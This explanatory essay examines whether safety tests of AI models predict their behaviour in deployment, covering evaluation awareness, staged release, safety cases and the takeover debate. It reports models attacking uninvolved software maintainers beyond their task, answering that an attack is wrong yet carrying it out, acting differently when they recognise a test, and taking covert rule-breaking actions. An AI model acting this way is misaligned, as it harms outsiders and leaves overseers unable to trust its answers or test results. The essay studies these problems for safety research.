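The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack maintainers of real software who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using to continue its task and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

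After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked when their answers described the attack as harmful, though for some the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

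A tester who only asked questions would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about what the models would do. In these situations, Mythos 5's answers were almost no evidence of how it would act. People also sometimes act against their stated principles, but an examiner usually treats a person's clear answer as some evidence of how they will act.

The institute also built 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was isolated. It measured how often eight models tried to deliver harmful software to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of that, the institute examined its written reasoning for the reasons.

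| Model | Runs that reached this stage | Usual reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
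| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored perfectly, but their scores support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave in easier circumstances, and even weaker evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack wrong or outside its task, which is a much better reason to expect restraint elsewhere. But it may also have recognised the exercise as a test of its behaviour.

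### Can models tell tests from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines the comparison between tests and deployment more directly than any difference in subject or length, because the test itself then affects the model's behaviour. Similarly, a student may be polite in a thousand lessons that the headteacher observes but rude in the others.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. Twelve models classified 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary conversations and programming sessions. The main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would produce 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google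 did better than its predecessors.

Part of the measured difference comes from the style of the records. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real conversation looked depended partly on which model had produced it, and every judge found Claude's conversations more natural. They adjusted for this, but the effect shows how hard it is to distinguish recognising a test from recognising a familiar style. Also, a model that can classify records when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

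To find out whether a model thinks it is being tested, researchers usually look at the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent while OpenAI was training its o3 model, although the training was aimed at capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

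A model can also distinguish tests from ordinary questions without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models. The detectors separated test questions from ordinary ones fairly well in all six, but at least 94 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. A detector's score for a question barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without showing any sign of this in its reasoning.

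The internal evidence also has a weakness, because test questions tend to share a standard layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that detectors of evaluation awareness mostly respond to this layout. When the researchers separated the format of questions from their purpose, the detectors no longer worked on freely written questions. A detector may therefore show only that the network distinguishes multiple-choice questions from chat, which would be little cause for concern.

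### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published a joint study of covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules or hides what it has done. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, in that study, inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models took such actions. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suppressing these features could have had other effects, so awareness may not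 explain the whole change.

Other results are weaker or point in different directions. In a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review of this work, inserting or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on open models. Another study found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, since a test has no real victims. According to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, RBC-Ukraine's report on a December 2026 OpenAI article, models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

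Telling a model plainly that it is being tested has a clearer effect. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) added one sentence about alignment testing to questions about whether to start a war, and all 20 models became less willing to start one. Developers should therefore be careful about what they tell a model, but the added sentence may have worked as an instruction to be cautious. The result is also less informative about a model that only suspects it is being tested.

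In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected it was being tested and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion might not explain the difference, because an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

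If awareness does matter, we can calculate how far it might distort a result. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20 per cent of those it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test cases, it will fail in about 3 per cent of them:

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.9

If it mistakes only 5 per cent of real cases for tests, its failure rate in deployment will be about 19 per cent:

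0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.05

This is the same adjustment as for New York's ages, and it needs some test cases that the model did not recognise as tests. If the model recognises them all, the results contain no information about how it behaves in unrecognised cases, which make up nearly all of its real work. It is also hard to tell which group a case belongs to when the model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its output.

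The UK institute faced this problem with its 100 exercises. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were safer or only better at recognising the test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model spoke so often of being tested. That was probably the right decision, since more runs of the same tests could not have settled the question.

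### Making tests more like deployment

The obvious remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in later internal use. This is good evidence that the new tests resembled deployment in some important way. But as RBC-Ukraine reports, OpenAI accepts that fixed tests are limited to known risks and selected environments, and it also uses other AI agents to search for new failures. Such a search can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is.

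Testers can also take a real conversation, remove the last reply and let a new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the conversation still contained recognisable traces of the earlier model, even after they replaced nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but such conversations may not be available for a model nobody has used yet.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a partial check on whether tests look real. The developers of the language model Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so on prompts from real use. The rates were similar, except in one set of tests with attempts to get around its safeguards. Much higher rates in the tests would have been a clear warning, but similar rates are less reassuring because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without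 mentioning it.

Tests can give useful warnings even if they don't perfectly reproduce deployment. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, Sol, OpenAI found in tests that both had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests. It then changed which requests the models refuse, which partly solved the problem. A failure in a test is often easier to interpret than a success. A dangerous answer in an artificial conversation shows that the model can give that answer, and it would be rash to assume that it would do so only in artificial conversations.

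### Staged release

A company can also release a model to a few people first, watch what happens and stop if something goes wrong. This avoids much of the problem of unrealistic tests because the first users are real. Doctors do the same when they give a new drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next. OpenAI had released its long-running model only to staff, under monitoring, when the model's failures appeared, so the company could withdraw it, add safeguards and restore access. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. It judged the failures that were still missed to be of low severity.

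The rule of three limits this method too, and the first users may differ from later ones. For example, OpenAI's staff know how its models work and have little reason to attack them, but some members of the public will try hard to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent assessors continue their work during deployment, since some failures may appear only in unfamiliar environments.

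Staged release depends on someone noticing the failures and being able to undo them. Monitors missed most of Astra's poor work on safety tasks, and researchers found it because they happened to know what good work looked like. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its long-running model had published, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own entries. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the company released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour in September. Other developers can then test for the same behaviour, provided the first case is small enough for everyone to survive.

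### Looking inside, and making the whole case

Evidence about internal mechanisms could provide the known similarity that tests lack. If researchers could identify the mechanism that makes a model refuse a request, and show that it operates in both tests and deployment, a few tests might be enough.

Nobody can do this reliably yet for a large language model. The detectors of evaluation awareness show that researchers can easily find a signal without knowing what it represents. Attempts to control behaviour by changing a model's internal activity have had mixed success. In the experiment with risky financial material, researchers steered the damaged model's activity in a direction they had associated with honesty. It then did better on the honesty test than the undamaged model had. But the mechanism they had found evidently controlled only part of the problem, because the steered model still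 gave misaligned answers to more than 20 per cent of the other questions.

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence in one written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear power stations and aircraft. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain disaster, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. A safety case is useful because the developer has to state the assumption behind each step. For example, an argument from lack of skill fits GPT-5.5's clean record in the security exercises, and a reader can see that the argument would have to be made again for the next model.

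A developer can state its assumption that tests resemble deployment and still be wrong. If it is only 90 per cent sure of that assumption, the 10 per cent doubt remains however many tests the model passes. Combining kinds of evidence helps most when they have different weaknesses. A record of good behaviour, a written chain of reasoning and a report from an AI monitor may all fail together if the model recognises tests and the monitor is a copy of it.

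### The case nobody can try in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no method of this kind will be enough for the most powerful systems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers can test AI systems too weak to overpower humanity and survive their mistakes. But the methods they develop have to work on the first system that could overpower humanity, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back for repairs, and probes have failed because conditions in space differed from those on the ground.

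The target population here is AI systems that could take over, and no safe sample can include one. Testers can give a model a fake chance to take over, but a model able to use a real chance might also recognise the fake one. Similarly, the drug fialuridine was harmless to patients for four weeks but deadly after thirteen, so no number of four-week trials would have revealed the danger.

Paul Christiano, another prominent AI alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but said they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected that the book's argument depends heavily on a sudden leap in ability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, each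 generation will differ only slightly from the one before, so its failures will be a better guide to the next.

Christiano's distinction seems right. Smaller cases can be informative even if the decisive case is untested, just as a drug trial can be informative about a patient who wasn't in it. Failures in smaller cases are especially useful, because a single one refutes the claim that a training method always works. Successes support a conclusion about a stronger system only if it resembles the weaker ones in what produces the good behaviour, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee this. In the UK institute's exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to deliver an attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. There was a warning of the Astra result in the reasons GPT-5.5 gave for stopping, though not in its rate of zero.

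Soares sees Astra's poor work on safety research as a sign that nobody understands what is happening inside such systems, and he thinks developers should back off. Someone who agrees with Christiano could reply that this was the kind of small failure people can learn from, since researchers caught it in ordinary work and then built a test for it. But they caught it because they could still judge the work themselves. If a future system does research that its developers can't check, the same failure could go unnoticed for a long time.
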